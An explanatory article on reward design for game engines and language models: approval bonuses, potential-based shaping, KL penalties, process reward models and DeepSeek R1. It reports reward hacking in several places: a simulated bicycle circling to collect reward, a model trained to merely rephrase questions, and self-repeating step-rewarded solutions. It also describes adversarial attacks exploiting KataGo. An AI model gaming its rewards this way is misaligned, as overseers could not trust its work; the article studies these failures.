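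Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) did use human concepts in *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, a study of four-in-a-row, in which players place pieces on a small grid and try to line up four. They trained engines by self-play, and the best eight were rated about 90 Elo above the strongest human player in their data. The researchers gave the engines 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force a win within five moves. The engines missed the win in 45% of the puzzles, sometimes because they blocked the opponent instead of building their own threats.

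The researchers found that the network had learned to recognise three in a row, but they found no sign that it recognised two in a row, which human players also use. When they added a formula based on such human features to the network's evaluations and move probabilities, puzzle accuracy improved by 13%. A workshop abstract of the study, *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, gives a failure rate of 93% and an improvement of 15%. Neither version explains why the figures differ or whether the improvement is in percentage points, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Neither reports whether the formula helped the engines win more games.

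### Self-play checks only the positions it visits

Self-play corrects errors like these only if games reach a position where the error matters and the opponent punishes it. If neither side builds large rings, KataGo can misjudge them without losing any games because of it. If one side does build a ring but both sides misjudge it in the same way, the game's result may even confirm the mistake.

Kong and colleagues saw results of this kind in their test games. In 14.4% of the Connect Four positions that the solver scored as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win. In training, such a result teaches the network that a lost position is good. An engine can therefore be wrong even about an opening position it has seen thousands of times, if it has rarely seen the replies that would expose the mistake. In Chomp, the plain engine won from only 3–4% of its lost positions, so misleading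 results are probably a smaller part of the problem there.

A rare error also has very little effect on an engine's rating. Suppose an engine misjudges a type of position that comes up once in 10,000 games, and each time loses a game it should have won. Fixing the error would raise its expected score per game by 0.0001, or about 0.07 Elo. Detecting the improvement would take tens of millions of games. But an opponent who can create such a position at will could win almost every game.

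Adding variety to self-play helps only if it produces the right positions. KataGo already trained with noise in its move choices, handicap games and some deliberately strange openings. A large ring takes many moves by both players, so a few random moves are unlikely to create one. Evaluations of less-visited variations can be unreliable even on a small board. The announcement *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) says that most of the main drawn lines stayed stable, but that it is easy to find some variations whose evaluations changed a great deal from the 2024 version.

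Poor coverage doesn't fully explain the failure, since KataGo later trained on many games with rings and still lost to slightly different ones. It learned from the examples without learning a general rule. Tseng and colleagues note, however, that a human novice can easily learn to defend against the attack, and that the new versions are about as easy for a human to handle. A person who understands that a surrounded group dies when it runs out of liberties can apply the idea to a ring of any size, including one that has never appeared in a game. None of the three defences gave the network this idea directly, for example through an input that counts the liberties of large groups, so it's unclear how much that would help.

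### What a superhuman rating measures

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent this cycle. An engine with a superhuman rating scores better than the best people, given a certain amount of search, against the opponents it has met. The rating averages over the positions those games produce, and it is a poor predictor of how the engine would do against someone looking for its worst mistakes.

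Game engines that learned from results escaped many of the errors of experts, but they also acquired some that no competent player would make. How far to trust an engine over an expert therefore depends on the position. The early 3-3 invasion in Go came up in thousands of games between strong players, who had good reason to look for a refutation. KataGo's evaluation of large rings of stones wasn't tested in this way until someone set out to attack the engine.

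Rollouts by the same engine are not a safe way to settle such a disagreement, as was the case with the early backgammon rollouts of the slot. Exposing the error takes a different opponent, or an exact solver if the game is small enough to have one.

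## When a reward for a method changes what is learned

KataGo's misjudgement of large rings persisted because no opponent in training punished it. A reward for playing in an approved way can preserve a mistake even when opponents punish it every time. This depends mainly on how large the reward is and whether the learner keeps it.

### A panel of backgammon masters

Suppose a program learns backgammon by self-play while a panel of masters from 1988 grades its moves. Its reward for each game is the points it won or lost, plus a bonus b for every move the panel approves. It then faces a roll of double four from that year's World Cup final, for which expert commentators approved a play nearly 0.1 points worse than TD-Gammon's choice. For simplicity, assume the gap is exactly 0.1 and both plays lead to the same number of approved moves afterwards.

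If b is 0.12, the approved play earns 0.02 more than the better one, so the program learns to prefer the approved play. Further training will make the program's estimates for both plays more accurate, but the estimate for the approved play will still be higher. Any bonus above 0.1 has the same effect for as long as it stays in the reward.

With a bonus of 0.05, the program still learns the better play eventually, but it takes longer. The bonus shrinks the better play's advantage from 0.1 to 0.05 points, and the program needs about four times as many games to distinguish an advantage half as large from luck.

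Many backgammon decisions are much closer than this one. In Keith's rollouts, splitting with an opening 4-1 beats slotting by only 0.0087 points. Leading players of the 1980s nearly always slotted, so a bonus of 0.01 points for matching their choice would be enough to keep a program slotting. The same bonus would do no harm with an opening 2-1, where the masters' slot is the better play in Keith's figures.

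An approval bonus therefore changes a decision only if the panel is wrong and the better play's advantage is smaller than the bonus. A program that has learned the value of both plays will never give up more than b points on a single decision, because the bonus would not make up for a larger loss.

But the panel grades every move. Each side makes 25 to 30 moves in a normal game, so at 0.01 a move, approval could be worth up to 0.3 points a game, almost a third of an ordinary win. The program could also collect more approval by making games last longer, since ten extra approved moves are worth as much as the gap in the 1988 position. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favour long or delayed endings. Giving a bonus only once prevents this build-up, but it can still change which course of play the learner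 prefers.

### Why the cost depends on ability

The value of a method depends on who uses it, so a bonus that is harmless for one learner can harm another. In this invented example, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the approved method earns a bonus of 0.10.

| Learner | Wins with approved method | Wins with unfamiliar method | Rewards compared | Cost of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 40% | 0.60 against 0.40 | None |
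| Strong | 60% | 68% | 0.70 against 0.68 | 8 percentage points |
| Stronger still | 62% | 75% | 0.72 against 0.75 | None |

The weak learner would have chosen the approved method even without the bonus. The strong learner gives up 8 percentage points, or about 60 Elo, to get the bonus. The third learner chooses the unfamiliar method despite the bonus, because that method is so much better.

The third row assumes that the learner has practised both methods, and the bonus makes that less likely. For a weak learner, the bonus makes the unfamiliar method trail by 0.20 instead of 0.10, so the learner is less likely to try it and may never become good enough to win 75% of games with it. In that case the bonus lowers the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, even though it would not have changed which method a learner that had mastered both would choose.

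A developer who tests the bonus only while the learner is weak will find it harmless, and perhaps helpful if it stops the learner from wasting games on a method it can't handle yet. The developer needs to repeat the test as the learner improves.

A method can also suit a strong player better than a weak one. Tesauro's expert-trained network copied a blocking style that led to positions too difficult for it. A bonus for that style might hold back a weak player without harming an expert.

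### A bonus the learner has to pay back

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm reported training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the problem with numbers. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. It can eventually collect more than 100 points without reaching the goal.

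The designer can fix this by taking the 3 points away when the bicycle retreats. A step back then loses 4 points, so going back and forth loses 2 points overall, as it did before the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. The designer gives every state s, such as a position on the board, a number Φ(s), called its potential. At each step, the learner receives the extra reward

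F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In board games γ is usually 1, so delay makes no difference. According to the theorem, the best policy with this extra reward is also the best without it, whatever numbers the designer chose for Φ.

A game of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, shows why. The extra rewards, each discounted back to the start, are

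- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each potential between s₀ and s₃ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the game ends at s₃ and every final position has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends on where the game started, not on how the learner played, so it can't change which policy is best.

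In the next table, γ is 0.9 and each position's potential is a panel's opinion of it. Both games start from a position with a potential of 0.5. One then passes through positions the panel likes (0.8 and 0.9), and the other through positions it dislikes (0.1 and 0.2).

| Extra reward, discounted to the start | Game the panel likes | Game the panel dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | +0.220 | −0.410 |
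| Step 2 | +0.009 | +0.072 |
| Step 3 | −0.729 | −0.162 |
| Total | −0.500 | −0.500 |

The masters of 1988 could therefore have guided the program safely by grading positions and adding only the change in grade to its reward. Suppose they rated the position after their preferred double four 0.3 points above the one after TD-Gammon's play. The program would receive 0.3 points more for their play immediately, then lose the same 0.3 over the rest of the game. Which play it learned would then depend on the 0.1-point difference in results.

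Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that each keep a table of estimates, one for each move in each position. One learner gets such a bonus, and the other gets no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. Given the same experience, the two make identical corrections throughout training. They also choose moves in the same way, as long as the choice depends only on differences between estimates. The bonus therefore has the same effect as adding the panel's opinion to the starting estimates, which experience can overwrite.

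Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value of each position under best play. A progress label that uses such a value has the same form as a reward based on this potential, because both are based on the change in value from one step to the next.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the task. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that although no other form is safe for every possible task, another form may be harmless in a particular one. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robotics projects have used simpler bonuses that aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

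### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem identifies the best policy but does not cover how long a learner will take to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for example by steering the learner away from the positions it most needs to explore.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured such effects with a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid while seeing only nearby squares. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap lay between the agent and the goal, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt. In the other, a wall replaced the lava. They ran each version of the reward ten times on each task.

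Like the bicycle reward, the unsafe version rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent learned neither task in any of the 20 runs. An agent that moved back and forth between two squares could collect about as much reward as one that reached the goal.

The potential-based versions did better, but their results varied. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava raised the average success rate over training from 56% to 84%. One based on straight-line distance had no clear benefit and raised the share of early attempts that ended in the lava from 22.5% to 53.3%.

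The extra deaths follow from the rule that every final state, including death, must have a potential of zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used negative potentials that rose towards zero at the goal. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava gave an immediate extra reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about +0.12. Over a whole attempt, the extra rewards for dying and for reaching the goal add up to the same amount, so dying was never the best policy. But the agent died more often while it was learning this.

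With a narrower view, all ten runs without a bonus learned to reach the goal on the wall task, but three of the ten shortest-path runs never did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, which failed, and did not identify the cause.

Final potentials must still be set to zero. If the backgammon panel also graded final positions, the term γ³Φ(s₃) would stay in the total, and the program would gain by finishing in a position the masters liked. Bahrpeyma explains that the guarantee survives even if the panel changes its opinions during training, as long as each step uses its opinion of the old position at departure and of the new one on arrival.

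Other details that make no difference in theory can matter in practice. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) found that adding the same constant to every potential can make the guidance more effective, because the guidance's effect on exploration depends on the learner's initial estimates. Wiewiora's result was for learners that store their estimates in a table, and it doesn't automatically carry over to the large neural networks in modern engines.

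It is also hard to turn approval of moves into a bonus that doesn't change the best policy. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes and colleagues (2025) describe a method for converting any bonus into potential-based form. They also describe a later proof by Behboudian and colleagues that this conversion can change the best policy. Behboudian's group instead proposed gradually reducing the bonus to zero by the end of training.

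### Closeness to human play as a penalty

Developers can also reward familiarity without asking anyone to grade moves. They first train a policy to imitate people, then subtract a penalty when the learner departs from it. The learner maximizes

average reward − β × Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π₀(a)]

Here π(a) is the learner's probability for move a, and π₀(a), the prior, is the imitation policy's probability for the same move. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the learner favours moves that people rarely play. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

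*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

R(a) − β × (log[π(a) / π₀(a)] + 1) + constant = 0

where R(a) is the reward for move a. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(R(a) / β)

The best policy multiplies each move's prior probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Physicists have long known this as the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

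The formula shows how much better an unfamiliar move has to be. Take one move with a prior of 1 in 10,000, the odds Google gave for AlphaGo's move 37, and another with a prior of 0.2. The learner plays them equally often when

0.0001 × exp(R₁ / β) = 0.2 × exp(R₂ / β)

R₁ − R₂ = β × ln(0.2 / 0.0001) = β × ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6β

If the reward is the chance of winning and β is 0.05, the rare move needs an advantage of 0.38 to be as likely as the familiar one. So if the familiar move wins 50% of the time, the rare move has to win 88%. For the learner to play the rare move nine times as often as the familiar one, it would have to win 99%.

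A more ordinary improvement has little effect on the policy. If the rare move wins 68% of the time and the familiar one 60%, the rare move's probability relative to the familiar one rises by a factor of exp(0.08 / 0.05), or about 5. The familiar move, which started out 2,000 times as likely, is still about 400 times as likely. Longer training only brings the policy closer to these proportions. A smaller β helps, since at 0.01 the rare move needs an advantage of only 7.6 percentage points to become as likely as the familiar one. But if the imitation policy gives a move a probability of exactly zero, no reward can raise it.

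A mild penalty can still be useful. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested one in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players both cooperate and compete. They applied it while the program was choosing its moves, not during training. With a weight of 0.001, the program scored about 5% higher against human-like opponents than without a penalty. With a weight of 0.1, it predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much as imitation, but it was weaker than with the milder penalty. Diplomacy gives players reasons to act in ways others expect, which chess and Go mostly do not.

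Jacob and colleagues also mention AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. During self-play, DeepMind penalized AlphaStar for departing from the policy it had first learned from human games, partly to help it explore, and it still reached expert human level.

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off, although their reference model is usually an earlier version of the same model. In mathematical training runs, *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a fairly strong penalty delayed training collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy. The theoretical analysis in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) suggests that the penalty helps when the reference model is capable and can hinder learning when it is weak.

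### How the prior fades in AlphaGo's search

AlphaGo also relied on a policy trained on human games, but that policy's influence fades during each search. The search rule behind move 37 adds c · P · √N / (1 + n) to a move's average result Q, where P is the probability the policy gives the move, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. P therefore counts for less as n grows.

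Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that this rule approximately solves a penalised problem like the one above. The shares of passes that go to each move come close to maximizing the average result minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The weight of the penalty is

λ = c × √N / (A + N)

where A is the number of legal moves and N the number of passes so far. For a long search, λ is roughly c / √N, so a hundred times as many passes reduce it to a tenth. The rule measures the distance between the two policies in the opposite direction, so the exponential formula doesn't apply exactly.

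The advantage that a rare move needs is still easy to calculate. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) observes that at the optimum, all moves have the same total. If the two moves from the earlier example each receive half the passes, equal totals require

Q₁ − Q₂ = c × (0.2 − 0.0001) × √N / (N / 2) ≈ 0.4c / √N

With c at 5, the rare move needs a lead of about 0.006 after 100,000 passes and 0.002 after a million. AlphaGo scores results from −1 to +1, so these leads equal 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points in the chance of winning. The same move needed a lead of 38 percentage points under the fixed penalty.

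But the search has to try the move first, and a low prior can delay that for a long time. With the invented figures used earlier to explain move 37, the search takes about 50,000 passes to try the move. A shorter search would miss it, however good it was.

A larger c keeps the search closer to its prior, so the results take longer to outweigh it. Developers can use this to keep an engine close to human play. Jacob and colleagues combined a policy trained on professional Go games with a search of only 50 passes a move. At the best setting of c, the search predicted 58.5% of professionals' moves, compared with 57.8% for the policy alone. Searches of this kind also won more than 85% of their games against the imitation policies they started from.

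### Which kinds of guidance training can undo

A developer can also gradually reduce an approval bonus to zero, as Behboudian's group proposed. The learner then needs enough further training to practise the methods that the bonus had discouraged. The table sorts human guidance by what happens to it as training or search continues.

| Kind of guidance | Examples | Effect of more training or search | Can the learner unlearn it? |
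|---|---|---|---|
| Human input | Counts of the pawns sheltering a king | Results determine how much weight it gets | Yes |
| Starting point | AlphaGo Master's imitation of human games; a potential-based bonus | Results correct it | Yes, if the learner keeps trying alternatives |
| Fading guide | Human move probabilities in AlphaGo's search; an approval bonus that shrinks to zero | Its influence declines | Yes, if search or training goes on long enough |
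| Permanent reward | The 1988 panel's bonus; a fixed penalty for leaving human play | The learner satisfies it more exactly | No, although a large enough advantage in results can outweigh it |

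## Rewarding reasoning steps in language models

A backgammon program that gets a permanent bonus for moves its teachers approve of can keep making their mistakes. Rewarding the steps of a language model's reasoning also rewards a method, so it could have the same effect. But most of the labels used for these rewards don't record approval, and some involve no human judge.

### One solution, labelled step by step

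A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution, using example steps that people or programs have labelled. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the labelling with a school problem. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The answer is 14.

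The invented solution below is wrong. Each percentage shows how often a model continuing from that point would reach the right answer. Before the first step, the figure is 60%. The approval comes from a teacher who expects pupils to call the numerator x.

| Step the model writes | Correctness | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Progress | Teacher's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write the fraction as 2k/5k." | Valid | 75% | +0.15 | No: there is no x |
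| "So the numerator and denominator are in the ratio 2 to 5." | Valid | 75% | 0 | Yes |
| "The denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator, so 5k = 6k − 7." | Valid | 90% | +0.15 | Lukewarm |
| "So k = 7, and the numerator is 7." | Invalid: the numerator is 2k, or 14 | 5% | −0.85 | Yes, at a glance |

The teacher dislikes the opening step, although it is valid and useful. The remark about the ratio is valid and pleasing but isn't useful. The last line looks like a tidy ending but contains the only mistake.

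To train a process reward model on the correctness labels, a developer gives it each solution up to the end of a step and has it estimate the probability r that the step is valid. With y = 1 for a valid step and y = 0 for an invalid one, training reduces

−[y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r)]

For the last line of the table, y is 0. The loss is 1.61 for an estimate of 0.8 and 0.05 for an estimate of 0.05. If the developer used the teacher's approval as y instead, the same formula would train the model to give 2k/5k a low estimate and the false ending a high one.

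Developers use the finished reward model in two ways. The first is to choose among several solutions to a problem. Suppose it scores the four steps of one solution 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.047. Another attempt has the same first three scores but ends correctly, with 0.96 for its last step. The product is 0.90, so the program returns that attempt. This doesn't change the model that wrote the solutions.

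The scores can also serve as rewards in training, which makes highly scored steps more likely in future solutions. Errors in the scores are more dangerous in this use, because a model trained on the scores for long enough can learn to write whatever the process reward model overrates.

### What the first step labels recorded

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The DeepMind team used a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a mistaken step.

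To label the steps, annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a mistaken step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers, with only five worked solutions as examples | 16.6% | 12.4% |
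| Imitation of worked solutions, then rewards from a process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions, then rewards from an outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

In each case a reward model also picked the answer from 96 attempts. The outcome reward model, which learned only from whether final answers were right, did as well as the process reward model. Uesato and colleagues were surprised that its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

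The figures for mistaken steps are also uncertain. They come from 200 solutions per model, and annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it, and rises to 22.8% if one annotator is enough.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected far more labels on MATH, a harder set of problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly gave labellers solutions that the current process reward model had rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, and estimated that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as an ordinary one.

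"Let's Verify Step by Step" used the process reward model only to pick among answers and did not train the solver on its scores. On 500 test problems, the model picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

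The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size, which they attribute to step labels easing the credit problem. They attribute the difference from DeepMind's near-tie to the number of labels. In their data, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and the advantage appeared as the number of step labels increased.

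The instructions to the labellers don't fit well with Silver and Sutton's description of this paper as an example of reinforcing steps that match human examples. A step counted as positive if it was correct, reasonable in context, contained only calculations that a reader could easily verify, and made progress. It counted as neutral if it met every condition except making progress, and as negative otherwise. The labellers knew the final answer but had no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one path. Under these rules, the 2k/5k step would earn a positive label. Silver and Sutton's description better fits DeepMind's imitation of worked solutions.

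The labels still partly reflected human approval. Requiring calculations to be easy to verify tests legibility, so a correct step that was too large for the labeller to check would count as negative. This probably did little harm with the models of 2023, but it would matter more for a model that can safely take larger steps than its labellers can follow.

### Step labels computed from results

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with rollouts in *Math-Shepherd*. A second model completed the solution eight times from the end of each step, and a program checked the final answers. A step's label can be the share of completions that reach the correct answer, or "good" if at least one does. They used the second kind of label in training.

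These labels estimate how useful a step is for reaching the correct answer, rather than whether the step is valid. Suppose a step contains a mistake, but 10% of completions from it still reach the correct answer. The chance that at least one of eight completions does so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the simpler label for the mistaken step would be "good" more often than not.

Even so, the labels were useful as training rewards for two models of 7 billion parameters.

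| Model and test | Before reward training | Outcome reward model | Step rewards from Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step label should record the change in the chance of success rather than the chance itself. When they rewarded each step by a strong solver's chance of success from that point, the model learned only to rephrase the question. The strong solver could still succeed after every rephrasing, so each one earned a high reward. Rewarding the change gives a rephrasing nothing, much as the simulated bicycle earned nothing from going back and forth once going back cancelled its bonus.

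The label also depends on the model that finishes the solution, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. If the prover is the model in training, the labels add nothing, because ordinary training on results already credits steps, on average, by how much they change the chance of success. A very strong prover is no better, because it can recover from almost any bad step, so its labels barely separate good steps from bad ones.

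One kind of prover samples K attempts from the model in training and keeps a correct one if there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. A step that raises q from 10% to 20% therefore raises the prover's chance of success from 1 − 0.9ᴷ to 1 − 0.8ᴷ.

- With K = 1, the progress label is +0.10.
- With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 34% to 59%, so the label is +0.25.
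- With K = 32, it rises from 96.6% to 99.9%, so the label is only +0.03.

A moderately better prover therefore shows the difference most clearly, but a weaker one can also work. In training, a 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover both for itself and for a 9-billion-parameter model.

Adding progress labels to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over an outcome reward model at both model sizes, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. Earlier attempts with automatic step labels had gained only 1–2%. Setlur and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to exploration. An outcome reward discourages every step of a failed attempt, including the good steps that progress labels would reward. With some search, the trained model solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

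Progress labels based on a weak prover give no credit to a step that only a stronger solver could exploit, just as an attack that needs twenty exact moves looks bad when a club player plays it. Rewards based on results don't have this limit. Setlur and colleagues kept the outcome reward alongside the labels, so a model could still learn the value of such a step from its own successes.

### Why search in Go is hard to copy

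In May 2026 Eric Jang explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast why results alone are a poor training signal. He imagines two equally good Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games, and the extra win comes from a single better move. A method that reinforces all the winner's moves will reinforce thousands that made no difference. AlphaGo's search avoids this by finding a better choice for each move, regardless of who won the game. Language models trained on final answers have the same problem as the first method, and one attempt can run to more than 100,000 tokens, or word fragments.

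Copying the search would give language models a similar target for every step, but Jang sees several obstacles. In Go, a search can stop partway and rely on the network's value estimate, which the network learned from the results of real games. There is no equally dependable estimate for a half-finished argument.

The formula behind move 37 also relies on counting how often the search visits each move, and in Go the search returns to good moves many times. A language model can phrase its next thought in so many ways that it will almost never write the same one twice, so the counts do little to guide the search. Jang also suspects that such a search would be too greedy, favouring obvious thoughts that are correct but don't lead to a solution.

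Jang thinks looking ahead may still return in another form, but says the question is still open. Mathematics seems to suit looking ahead better than, say, a business negotiation, because a mathematician can often back up and see which paths look promising.

Simple forms of search have had mixed results. Uesato and colleagues tried choosing the best next step at every point, and got 1–2% more wrong answers than when they ranked complete solutions. Setlur and colleagues kept several partial solutions, extended each in three ways and discarded the least promising. With their progress labels, this search was over 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an outcome reward model. So step-by-step search can work in mathematics, but it needs good scores for unfinished solutions.

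Some problems do allow exact search. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated about 15,000 puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. A planning program that always finds the shortest solution then graded nearly a million steps. An impossible action scored 0, one that made the goal unreachable 0.25, one the agent would have to undo 0.5, a detour 0.75, and a best move 1. Adding these steps to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's data improved process reward models in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. As with the solver's moves in Chomp, the better labels came from exact calculation rather than expert opinion.

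### Why DeepSeek trained R1 on final answers

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in R1's development and gave them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found that in general reasoning it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek was also wary of neural reward models in general because they can be exploited and are expensive to retrain. All of these objections are about unreliable or expensive labels, and they are separate from the company's hypothesis that human examples hold a model back.

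R1-Zero's training compares the sixteen answers to each question with one another. Each answer's reward r becomes

(r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the sixteen answers are right and the format reward is the same for all, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all sixteen are wrong, correctness doesn't distinguish them, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. Step labels could still help there, because they can distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one.

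Rewarding final answers was enough to produce a large improvement. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both scores after training are above the average for human competitors.

The model's answers also grew longer. It began to check its work, reconsider earlier steps and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" increased suddenly. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded any of these habits, though most are ones a mathematics teacher would encourage. AlphaZero similarly learned something close to king safety from game results alone. The comparison is loose because R1-Zero started from a model trained on a great deal of human writing, some of it by people checking their work.

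R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason well without step labels. DeepSeek did not report a matching run with good step labels, so we can't tell whether they would have held the model back.

### Gains from step rewards since R1

Later experiments have found ways to use imperfect step scores. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of the problem. A model had to find the largest possible value of

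(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

for positive numbers. It assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4. The true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution was orderly and used plausible inequalities, so a process reward model gave it 0.736.

To fix this, they subtract the average score of the wrong attempts at the same question, here 0.643. The fluent mistake then earns only 0.093. Wrong attempts get no bonus on average, but training can still favour the better ones.

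With this correction, a model of 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.7% when trained on final answers alone. On problems from the 2023 AMC, another school competition, it scored 59.0% compared with 52.0%. The corrected version made eight attempts at each training question, while the final-answer version made sixteen. All scores are averages over ten runs.

A smaller experiment comes closer to rewarding agreement with human examples. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They rewarded each step whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, and penalised solutions that ran much longer than the reference. The model reached 63.7%, compared with 53.8% when they rewarded only final answers.

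However, its reasoning did not become more orderly. The abstract reports more valid steps, but in a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically sound throughout, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers. Rewarding each matching calculation had encouraged long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. Giving the final answer a tenth of the weight raised the share of sound solutions to 60% and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 61.1%. But giving it nine tenths of the weight lowered accuracy to 49.3%, which was worse than the accuracy from training on final answers alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards conflicted.

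The choice between results and step labels may also become less important. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that learned from 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. Writing out its checking before giving a verdict taught the model to find the faulty step. On ProcessBench, which tests that skill, it scored 77.7. A version that reasons at greater length scored 85.2, beating a process reward model with 72 billion parameters. Uesato and colleagues noticed a weaker form of the same effect in 2022.

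The models that improved when trained with step rewards after 2022 had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. Small models fail more often, so they learn less from rewards on final answers and have more to gain from labels on individual steps. These experiments don't address DeepSeek's objection, which is about what happens to a learned scorer when a much larger model is trained for much longer.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

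A correct final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when it is easy to guess. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared mathematics with a task in which a model reads two responses, criticises them and tries to pick the one people preferred. On MATH problems, right answers with wrong reasoning were extremely rare in every model they tested. On the preference task, correct verdicts often came with poor critiques, at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters.

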